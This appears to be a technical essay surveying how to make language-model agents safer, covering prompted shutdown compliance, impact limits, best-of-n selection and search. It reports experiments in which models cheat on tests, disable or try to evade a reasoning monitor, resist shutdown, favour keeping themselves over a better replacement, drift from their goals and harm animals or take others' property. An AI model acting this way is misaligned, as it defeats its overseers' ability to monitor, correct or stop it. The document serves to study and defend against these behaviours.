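The instruction makes test edits five times rarer but doesn't eliminate them. It also doubles the rate of deletion, because some of the runs that would have edited the test now take another shortcut. Subtracting 0.30 from one score in a maximizing agent doesn't change the other scores, but adding a sentence to the prompt can shift every probability.

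A designer could write "Subtract 0.30 from the score for editing tests" into the prompt. A model that reasons in writing might list the options, score them, subtract 0.30 from any that edit tests and pick the option with the highest score. The penalty would influence the choice only as far as the model tends to act on its written reasoning. The scaffold doesn't check that the command the model issues matches the option that scored highest.

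In a prompt, the three safety techniques become instructions not to resist being stopped, to avoid side effects, and to settle for a good enough option. How well they work then depends on how reliably the model follows instructions.

### The case for readable goals

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was state of the art, argue that a goal in plain language makes an agent safer. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Users can instead tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and a language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. Users can also add limits, such as "Do not harm humans". The agent stores its goals and plans as sentences, so people or a weaker AI can read them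 and stop a dangerous plan.

In two illustrative calculations, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control of a future human-level AI. Using language agents lowers that chance to 1.9% in the more cautious calculation and 0.05% in the other.

They also consider whether the language model could develop its own goals and hide them in its plans. They think this would be difficult, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. But in current coding agents such as Codex, the prompt describes the tools that the model's output can operate.

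The argument assumes that an agent follows the instructions in its prompt and that its written reasoning shows what it is about to do. Later experiments give some support to both assumptions, but the results differ greatly between models.

### An indifference correction in words

Hudson tested a prompt version of the corrigibility transformation, which rewards an agent as if it had refused to be stopped. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each received 64 coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests no solution can pass without cheating. Hudson told the models this and instructed them to cheat. Hudson also warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning, and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected a plan to cheat.

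In the first condition, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught. The second condition kept that goal and gave the models a way to disable the monitor. The third also let them disable it, but changed the goal to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without doing so.

| | No way to disable the monitor | Monitor can be disabled | Monitor can be disabled, transformed goal |
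| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformation should leave the rate of cheating unchanged, because it keeps the original goal, good or bad, and changes only how the agent responds to oversight. Every model disabled the monitor less often with the transformation. The rate fell from 100% to 0% for GLM-5-Turbo, from 87.5% to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5, and from 32.8% to 0% for GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused to disable the monitor even without the transformation.

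So these models can follow an abstract instruction to behave as if something will happen without making it happen. It's less clear whether indifference contributed to the result, since the transformed goal also directly orders the agent not to disable the monitor. Hudson could have tested this with a fourth condition that added only that order to the ordinary goal, but didn't. The distinction would matter if the agent found another way to avoid being stopped, because an indifferent agent would have no reason to use it, while an agent following an order about one monitor might.

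The drop in hidden reasoning is slightly better evidence, because the third prompt didn't forbid hiding and still mentioned that hiding could help. But that prompt also left out the words about not getting caught. And most of the hiding came from Kimi-K2.5, which tried it on 42.3% of tasks in the first condition, compared with less than 4% for each of the other models.

The experiment supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on one point. The monitor caught almost every model that cheated, just by reading its reasoning, and no attempt to hide the plan succeeded.

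### Asking an agent to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models obey an instruction to allow shutdown. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

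The researchers then added instructions to the user's message. When they told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they explained that this applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when they stated that the shutdown instruction had priority over every other instruction.

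The position of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models were consistently more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, even though it should have had more authority there. The article concludes that an instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in a 2025 reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that conflicting instructions may have confused the models. Thorstad reports that they completely removed the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them, also worked. Thorstad adds that the original experiment used a single task with nothing harmful at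 stake, and that the resistance hardest to remove came from one model.

If the reply is right, the models resisted shutdown because they were told to finish the problems, which is a reason to worry about goals written in plain language. The instruction "Solve these problems" left open what to do about a shutdown, and some models chose badly. Adding a few sentences was enough to fix this, whereas a maximizer scored on the number of problems it solves would keep resisting however clearly anyone explained the shutdown.

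*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers many more situations. It inserts a stop request into the history of a half-finished task and records how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a program to check the request's digital signature. The test used six wordings of the request at ten points in each task and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

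Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the benchmark tasks without a signature check, so the stop request was unverified text. They also hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results that the model read while working. Stopping in response to a fake request counts as a mistake. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
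| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, most models that reliably obeyed real requests also obeyed many fake ones. Qwen and Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but also a large share of the real ones. An indifference correction avoids this tradeoff because the designer ties it to a particular event, such as a button press. A request in the prompt is only text, so the model has to guess where it came from.

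A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the model stops. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the program had confirmed the request. In 18.5% of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but picked the option for postponing, so some may be less serious than they sound. Others were plainly about finishing the task. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and still postponed, because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When told in a different request that the token budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

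With the signature check available, models were most likely to comply when the request said the team had cancelled the task, probably because cancelling the task also removes the goal that would compete with the order to stop.

A model's text doesn't always explain why it failed to comply. On SWE-bench Verified, 52.1% of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model neither refused nor postponed, and usually carried on working. A monitor that searched only for explicit refusals would miss these failures.

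### Deciding on one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's assigned role affects its advice. Each of their 1,000 scenarios gives benchmark results for an AI system in use and a possible replacement, which is better on average by up to 5 percentage points. The model answers each scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the current system when assigned that role but recommends switching when assigned the role of the replacement.

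A program that subtracted one average from the other and applied a fixed threshold would score 0%, because its advice would be the same in both roles. Of the 23 models, 13 scored above 40%. The lowest rate was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. When models played the current system, they often brought up switching costs that weren't in the scenario, and when they played the replacement, they dismissed those costs. Reversals were most common when the replacement was less than 2 points better.

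The measure's name may overstate what it measures, because a model that argues for whichever side it represents would produce the same reversals even if it had no preference for its own survival. But one sentence about the model's role often outweighed the numbers in the prompt, which makes it harder to steer an agent with such numbers.

More reasoning usually reduced the effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. In Qwen3-30B, the rate was 76.6% for the non-reasoning version and 33.2% for the reasoning version. This fits the idea that models are more likely to use the numbers when they write out a comparison, although even models that reasoned at length often reversed themselves.

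### Goals that fade during a run

Each of these tests covers a single decision. During a long run, the goal is a few sentences at the start of a growing history that includes everything the agent has done so far.

In 2025, Arike and colleagues used a simulated investment fund to test whether agents keep to a goal written in the system prompt. The prompt set a goal, such as maximizing profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. Several models drifted from their original goal, mainly because they continued patterns already present in the text.

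Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. If $S$ is the money in stocks that fit the system prompt's goal, $M$ the money in stocks that fit the opposite goal and $B$ the total, they define drift as

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S - M}{B}.$$

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models' drift stayed at or very near zero.

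The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and usually increased it. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Each model had only ten runs per experiment, and results varied a lot between runs. Results also depended heavily on the setting in a second simulation, of an emergency room. Still, this situation is realistic for coding agents, since a scaffold may well hand a half-finished repair from a cheap model to a stronger one.

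Correcting the goal during a run can fail for the same reason. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The new prompt replaced $g$ in the policy $\pi(a \mid g, h)$, but $h$ still contained 15 steps of pursuing the old goal. A maximizing agent doesn't have this problem when its utility function is changed, because it scores its next action with the new function regardless of what it did before.

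A short test of obedience doesn't predict which models will drift. When the user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it drifted easily in the other experiments. Clearer wording helped some models. GPT-5-mini, for example, recovered reliably only when the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held.

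Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a goal in plain language to keep its meaning in new situations. It apparently did for several of these models, which could state the right goal but failed to act on it.

### Impact limits in words

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a prompted impact limit. A language model directs two tractors harvesting corn. Whenever an animal, a hay bale or a rock blocks the way, the program stops the tractor and the model chooses whether to drive over it or go around. The tractor usually loses 2 units of fuel by going around and 10 by hitting a rock, but none by driving over an animal or a bale.

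All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they could act on a penalty stated in the prompt. In only one of the prompt's two versions, the researchers also told the models that their team's score depended partly on whether they behaved morally, without defining "morally" or mentioning animals.

| Model | Animals run over, with the moral criterion | Animals run over, without it | Hay bales run over, with the moral criterion |
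| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 5, which ran over 17.8% of animals with the moral criterion but had no comparable run without it. For most of the other models, the criterion had a very large effect, even though the prompt never asked them to spare animals. The models inferred that killing a pig counts without being told, whereas a designer who writes a conventional penalty has to decide in advance which effects count or define a general measure such as attainable utility.

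The instruction is also less precise than a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol went around 99% of the hay bales with the instruction and flattened 99% of them without it. The effect of fuel use was also gradual. An agent that subtracts a fixed 5 points for killing an animal would always go around if that took 2 extra units of fuel and never if it took 8. Sonnet 5 instead ran over 17% of the animals when going around took 1 extra unit and 38.7% when it took 8. Some models ran over animals even when going around took no extra fuel, which the smallest penalty would have prevented.

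The standard prompt included four bullet points about how the tractor works, which could weaken the instruction even though none of them mentioned animals. Without them, Sonnet 5 ran over about 3% of the animals instead of 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4% instead of 39%. Filler text of the same length did not weaken the instruction in this way. Brazilek and colleagues think the bullet points encouraged the models to respond like a driver following a manual. The prompts of coding agents consist mostly of similar operating instructions.

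Naming the harm worked better than a general appeal. When the researchers told two models that animal treatment was part of the score, the share of animals run over fell from 19.0% to 0.6% for Sonnet 5 and from 7.5% to 0.4% for Haiku 4.5. Naming harms helps only with the ones that somebody thought to include.

The scaffold also mattered. The models could take corn from a neighbour's field, and all of them did. The moral criterion made no significant difference to how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the program never prompted the models for a decision about the theft, as it did for each animal. The neighbour's corn was only one of several targets on a list. For the coding agent, this suggests that "avoid side effects" would work better if the scaffold paused before a deletion, listed the alternatives and prompted the model to choose.

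Reasoning mattered here too. With the moral criterion in place, Haiku 4.5 ran over 4.5% of the animals when it could reason first and 94.3% when it couldn't.

### Asking for a good enough choice

A quantilizer is harder to write into a prompt than a limit on harm. Telling an agent to "find a solution that is good enough" might make it less extreme, but the safety guarantee of quantilization comes from its $1/q$ bound on how much more likely any action can become, and a sentence in a prompt doesn't impose that bound. If "do whatever it takes" raised the probability of deleting the database from 1% to 30%, a factor of 30, nothing in the loop would prevent it.

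Spelling out the procedure can make things worse. Suppose the prompt asks the model to list ten different solutions, rank them by how likely they are to make the test pass, and choose at random between the top two. The list is not a sample from the base distribution, as quantilization with $q = 0.2$ would require, because a rare solution takes up one line, just like a common one. If deleting the database gets onto the list and ranks first or second, the agent deletes it half the time, compared with 5% of the time for the real quantilizer in the earlier example.

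## Verifier scores that choose among sampled candidates

A scaffold can enforce a limit that a sentence in the prompt can't. It calls the model $n$ times with the same prompt to get $n$ proposed commands, has a verifier (a program or another model) score them, and runs only the command with the highest score. This is called best-of-$n$ sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as simple, popular and well-performing.

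The verifier's score is an operative objective, because the running agent compares complete commands on it before executing one.

### Five proposals for the failing test

Suppose the model proposes what careful programmers would do, and the verifier uses the scores from the quantilization example, which rank deleting the database first and asking the user last. With five proposals, the scaffold deletes the database if at least one of them is a deletion, which has a chance of $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. It asks the user only if all five proposals are questions, which has a chance of $0.3^5$, or 0.2%.

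In general, let $F(a)$ be the probability that a single proposal scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ proposals scores no higher than $a$ only if all of them do, so if no two options have the same score,

$$\pi_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n.$$

The last column of the table subtracts the impact penalties from the earlier example, which lower the scores to −5, 5, 6 and 4.

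| Option | One proposal | Best of 5 | Quantilizer, $q = 0.2$ | Best of 5 with impact penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the database | 1% | 4.9% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Edit the test | 9% | 36.1% | 45% | 0.7% |
| Repair the function | 60% | 58.8% | 50% | 99.0% |
| Ask the user | 30% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

Best-of-5 and the quantilizer delete the database almost equally often, and for a similar reason. An action can't win unless at least one proposal contains it, so

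$$\pi_n(a) \le 1 - (1 - \pi_0(a))^n \le n\,\pi_0(a),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base distribution. No action becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was, and the quantilizer's bound on expected harm carries over with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so the bound holds however wrong they are. When a bug gave deletion 20 points instead of 10, the policy trained with a KL penalty deleted the database 88% of the time. Best-of-5 with the same bug still deleted it 4.9% of the time, and even a deliberately sabotaged verifier couldn't raise that figure.

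The quantilizer draws evenly from the top fifth of the base distribution, whereas best-of-5 takes only about two thirds of its choices from there. With a small code change, a scaffold can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing twenty proposals and choosing at random among the four with the highest scores. This again makes any action at most five times as likely as under the base distribution. Nobody has to write down the base distribution, because sampling from the model supplies it.

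Researchers usually describe best-of-$n$ by its KL divergence from the base instead. Many papers said this divergence was exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-5, the formula gives 0.81, while the true value in the table is 0.55. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, although the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

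The factor $n$ is more useful for safety than the KL divergence, because raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand can add as little as 0.006 to the divergence.

An impact penalty works here as it does in a maximizing agent, provided the verifier can accurately predict each command's effects before it runs. With the penalty, the scaffold deletes the database only if all five proposals are deletions. An indifference correction is relevant only if the score depends on whether the agent gets to finish. A verifier that estimates the chance of an eventual pass would give a higher score to a command that disables the stop signal, and the correction could cancel that advantage.

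### Choosing steps or choosing whole runs

A coding agent makes many decisions in a run, so small risks add up. Over twenty decisions, best-of-5 has a 63% chance of deleting the database at least once, almost the same as the earlier quantilizer's. The model generates a hundred proposals over those decisions, any of which could be a deletion, and the verifier selects a deletion whenever one is proposed.

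The scaffold could instead let the model attempt the whole task five times and keep the attempt with the highest score. Any given run then becomes at most five times as likely as it would be without selection. With step-by-step selection, the factors multiply, so a run of twenty steps can become as much as $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, times as likely.

This matters most for harms that take several unlikely steps. Suppose the colleagues lose their work for good only if the agent deletes the backups, disables the stop signal and deletes the database. Each action has a base probability of 1% at its step and gets the highest score there. Without selection, the agent takes all three steps in one run in a million. Choosing the best of five candidates at each step raises this to 118 in a million, while choosing among five whole runs raises it to at most 5 in a million.

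Choosing among whole runs doesn't help with a harm that takes only one step. Without selection, 18% of runs with twenty decisions contain a deletion. If those runs get the highest scores, the best of five contains a deletion 63% of the time, the same as before. A quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ over whole runs would do worse, at 91%, because it multiplies the risk of a whole run by five, even though it does so only once.

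Beirami and colleagues report that choosing text one block at a time generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to choosing among complete outputs, with a tenth as many candidates.

Whole runs are hard to sample because their actions have real effects. To compare five finished runs, the scaffold has to execute all five, and if one deletes the shared database, the database stays deleted even if the verifier picks another run. The scaffold can avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the code and the database and then applying only the winning patch. It can't isolate emails, payments or requests to another company's server this way. Replaying the winning commands on the real database may also fail if colleagues have changed it in the meantime.

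The model also can't write out five complete runs in advance, because its later commands depend on results it hasn't seen yet, such as which tests fail. Something would have to predict those results.

### Why more candidates can make the result worse

Increasing $n$ also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually exceeds what the item is worth. The candidate with the highest score is likewise often one the verifier overrates. The paper uses the term "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where selecting by a flawed score lowers true quality while the score keeps rising.

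To see how this happens, rank all possible outputs by the verifier's score, so that $u = 0$ is the lowest and $u = 1$ the highest. Let $r(u)$ be the true quality of the output at rank $u$. The average true quality of best-of-$n$ is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$ as $n$ grows. If quality improves with rank over most of the range but collapses at the very top, increasing $n$ first raises the average quality of the selected candidate, then lowers it. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under common conditions, this average has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

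The coding agent shows two of these patterns. If deletion does 50 points of harm that the score leaves out, the average score minus harm rises from 5.81 with one proposal to 6.13 with two, then falls to 5.41 with five and −0.17 with twenty. If the harm is 100 points, as in the quantilization example, the average falls from 5.31 with one proposal to 5.14 with two and 2.96 with five.

Khalaf and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments. In one, they drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and constructed a true reward that matched the verifier's score except at the top of the ranking, where the two moved in opposite directions. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, a less greedy rule achieved about 10% more true reward than taking the highest score, from about 50 candidates upwards.

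In another experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose judgments they treated as the true measure of quality. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True quality rose and then fell in some of these tests too.

### Softer selection

The less greedy rule is soft best-of-$n$. It draws $n$ candidates with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and picks candidate $i$ with probability

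$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base distribution. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. For any $\lambda$, no action becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because it still has to appear among the $n$ candidates.

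Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting to tune, the mean $\mu$ of a Poisson distribution. It draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and takes the best. If the scores are spread evenly, the result is almost the same as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and at equal average reward their KL divergences from the base differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson also never makes an action more than $\mu + 1$ times as likely as it is under the base, whereas a KL penalty with unlimited scores has no such fixed limit.

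The HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting. It needs sample outputs that have both a verifier score and a measure of true quality, for instance from a judge that is too expensive to use all the time. For soft best-of-$n$, HedgeTune increases $\lambda$ until the covariance between rank and true quality among the selected outputs reaches zero. Beyond that point, favouring higher scores no longer improves true quality.

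The calibration sample must contain the failures that matter. If 1% of proposals are deletions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A disaster that occurs once in 100,000 proposals will almost certainly be missing from the sample, so HedgeTune may select more sharply than is safe. The limit on $n$ doesn't require the disaster to appear in the sample. If the base rate is at most one in 100,000 and the designer will accept one in 1,000, then $n$ can be as high as 100.

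### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. A reward model judges typical outputs fairly well but can badly overrate unusual ones. They therefore train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on responses that differ from its training data, and they subtract this error $\alpha(y)$ from the score:

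$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y).$$

The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per question. The small network was trained only on responses to training questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
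| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. But on the two benchmarks that the small network hadn't trained on, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. So part of the penalty's success there comes from the weakness of this reward model.

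The formula measures how unusual a response is and does not measure its effects, although it looks like an impact penalty. For a coding agent, it might penalize an ingenious repair and fail to penalize a deletion command, because the command is short, ordinary text.

Yu and colleagues consider their method better than an earlier one that keeps the whole distribution of selected outputs close to the base. They call the earlier method too conservative because it penalizes every unusual output equally, including those the reward model judges correctly. The same criticism applies to quantilization. But a quantilizer's guarantee requires no estimate of where the verifier goes wrong, whereas the cautious score depends on how accurate its estimate $\alpha$ is.

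### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

In those experiments, the selected outputs were only text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Like a coding agent, it acts in a loop, and selection takes place at every step.

At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short movements. A verifier simulates each one and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the verifier. In one condition it used the wrong object positions, and in the other two it simulated an arm that responds too weakly or too strongly. The table shows the results over all 60 tasks, with the three kinds of error pooled.

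| | Completed the task safely | Violated a safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection helped on average even with a faulty verifier, but the verifier's errors removed nearly half of the gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the reduction in violations. Results were much worse on some groups of tasks. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

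Increasing the safety penalty doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tested a rule that rejects every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe and picks the best of the rest. When object positions contained errors, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The verifier had predicted no violation in any of these cases, so a larger penalty would not have ruled those movements out. An impact penalty on a coding agent's commands could fail in the same way, since comparing more commands makes it more likely that one of them would do damage the verifier doesn't predict.

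Soft selection raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points for the two errors in the arm's response and by about 1 point for errors in position, and it reduced violations. Adjusting the weights of the safety and progress scores worked less well. For errors in position, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, and the robot then violated more constraints.

### Whether to trust what the model proposes

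The bound multiplies whatever risk the base distribution already has, and a coding agent's proposals come from a model that developers may have trained heavily on rewards. In the earlier example of a task that nobody can solve honestly, pass/fail training produced a model that edits the test 91% of the time and deletes the database 9% of the time. Best-of-5 would delete the database in about 38% of cases, which is within the bound's limit of 45%.

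One answer is to draw the proposals from an earlier version of the model, trained only to imitate careful people, and to use the later version as the verifier. The bound holds for any verifier, so the reward training can't weaken it. But the earlier model will probably be less capable.

Developers can also estimate the base risk by testing single proposals. If 3,000 independent tests produce no harmful proposal, developers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful proposals is below about one in 1,000, and that the risk with best-of-5 is below about five in 1,000 per decision. This estimate is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and it would be unreliable if the model behaved well because it recognized a test. Random samples are much less informative about an agent that searches all actions for the highest score, because they may never include the action it picks.

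The verifier can only choose among the model's proposals, so it can't select a correct solution or a disastrous one that the model would never propose. If one proposal in 1,000 contains a correct repair, the scaffold must sample about 700 proposals for an even chance of including one, and the bound on harm then rises to 700 times the base model's level. Training a better model would make correct repairs more common and reduce the number of proposals needed, but reward-based training can make the base model less trustworthy.

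An impact penalty has a related weakness, since it can only help select the least bad of the available candidates. The scaffold can deal with this by always adding a harmless candidate, such as asking the user. A penalized command then runs only if it scores higher than asking.

### Power-seeking without maximizing

Limiting how strongly an agent optimizes doesn't necessarily stop it from seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. Going left leads to death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Each utility function that ranks death highest can be turned into two that favour staying alive, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

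They prove that this kind of counting applies to any decision rule that is "retargetable", meaning that a change in its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Maximizers meet this condition, and so do some rules that don't maximize, such as a quantilizer that starts from an even distribution over the three outcomes. The quantilizer qualifies because swapping two outcomes' scores swaps their probabilities.

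The condition can fail when the model rarely proposes avoiding a stop and few proposals are sampled. Suppose the model accepts the stop in 98% of its proposals and avoids it in two ways, each in 1% of proposals. Best-of-5 then accepts the stop at least 90% of the time whatever the scores are, because all five proposals accept it that often. No change to the scores can make avoiding the stop more likely than accepting it, so the theorem doesn't apply. With 100 proposals, the guaranteed rate falls to 13%, and the scores can redirect the agent.

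The theorem also counts possible settings without showing which ones a developer will choose, and a verifier that scores code quality is far from a random choice among all utility functions. Still, developers have no general reason to expect mild selection alone to prevent power-seeking.

### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers would significantly reduce performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they probably wouldn't be cost-effective. It favours short-sighted training combined with an overseer's approval, as in MONA, and notes that most other ways of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems.

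The objection is strongest when the alternative is an agent that can reliably find the best action. A basic language-model agent samples a single action, and quantilized selection scores better than that. In the coding example, the average score is 6.31 for one proposal, 7.86 for best-of-5 and 8.05 for the quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-$n$ beats a single proposal at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 83% for 5 proposals and 99% for 100. Going from 5 to 100 proposals raises that limit by about 16 percentage points but multiplies the harm bound by twenty. When the verifier is unreliable, as in the experiments by Khalaf and Khattar, milder selection can improve both performance and safety.

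This drawback matters when good solutions are rare, as with the repair that takes 700 proposals. DeepMind's preferred method avoids it by working during training, so the finished agent needs no selection step. That method offers no guarantee either. *MONA* (2025) acknowledges that an agent trained this way could still find a reward hack, but argues that finding one by accident is much less dangerous than optimizing for it.

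Adding best-of-$n$ to such an agent could undo some of that benefit. Even if the model proposes a hack only by accident, a verifier that scores each step by its chance of eventual success would select it. Scoring each step by an overseer's approval at the time, as in MONA's training, would avoid rewarding a hack for its later success.

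## Lookahead search and penalties on predicted effects

A verifier that scores a proposed command has to judge it from its text. In lookahead search, a program predicts the situations each command would lead to, has the verifier score them, and executes the command whose predicted situations score best. These scores are the closest equivalent in a language-model agent to the utilities that a maximizing agent compares.

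### How the search works

Suppose the coding agent faces the failing test again. One round of search has five steps.

1. The language model proposes several commands.
2. A world model predicts the state of the system after each command.
3. An evaluator scores each predicted state, or the program repeats steps 1 and 2 from there to look further ahead.
4. The program passes the scores back up the tree. A command's value is that of the best continuation after it, or an average over the continuations examined.
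5. The program executes the command with the highest value, reads the real result and starts again.

In 2023, Hao and colleagues introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which used a language model as the world model and explored its predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its effort between promising and neglected branches. In Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from the same year, a language model proposes the actions and estimates the values. Koh and colleagues built a search agent for websites that, according to Shahnovsky and Dror, combines several lines of reasoning from a model into one value per page, which makes the value sensitive to small differences between pages.

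*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the predictor in such systems a text world model. It takes a state and an action and returns a text description of the next state, such as a web page, a terminal's output or a user's reply. Some models predict the whole next state, and others predict only what changes. A language model can make the prediction itself or write a program that does. *WorldCoder*, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) mentions, builds a model of its environment in Python and plans with it.

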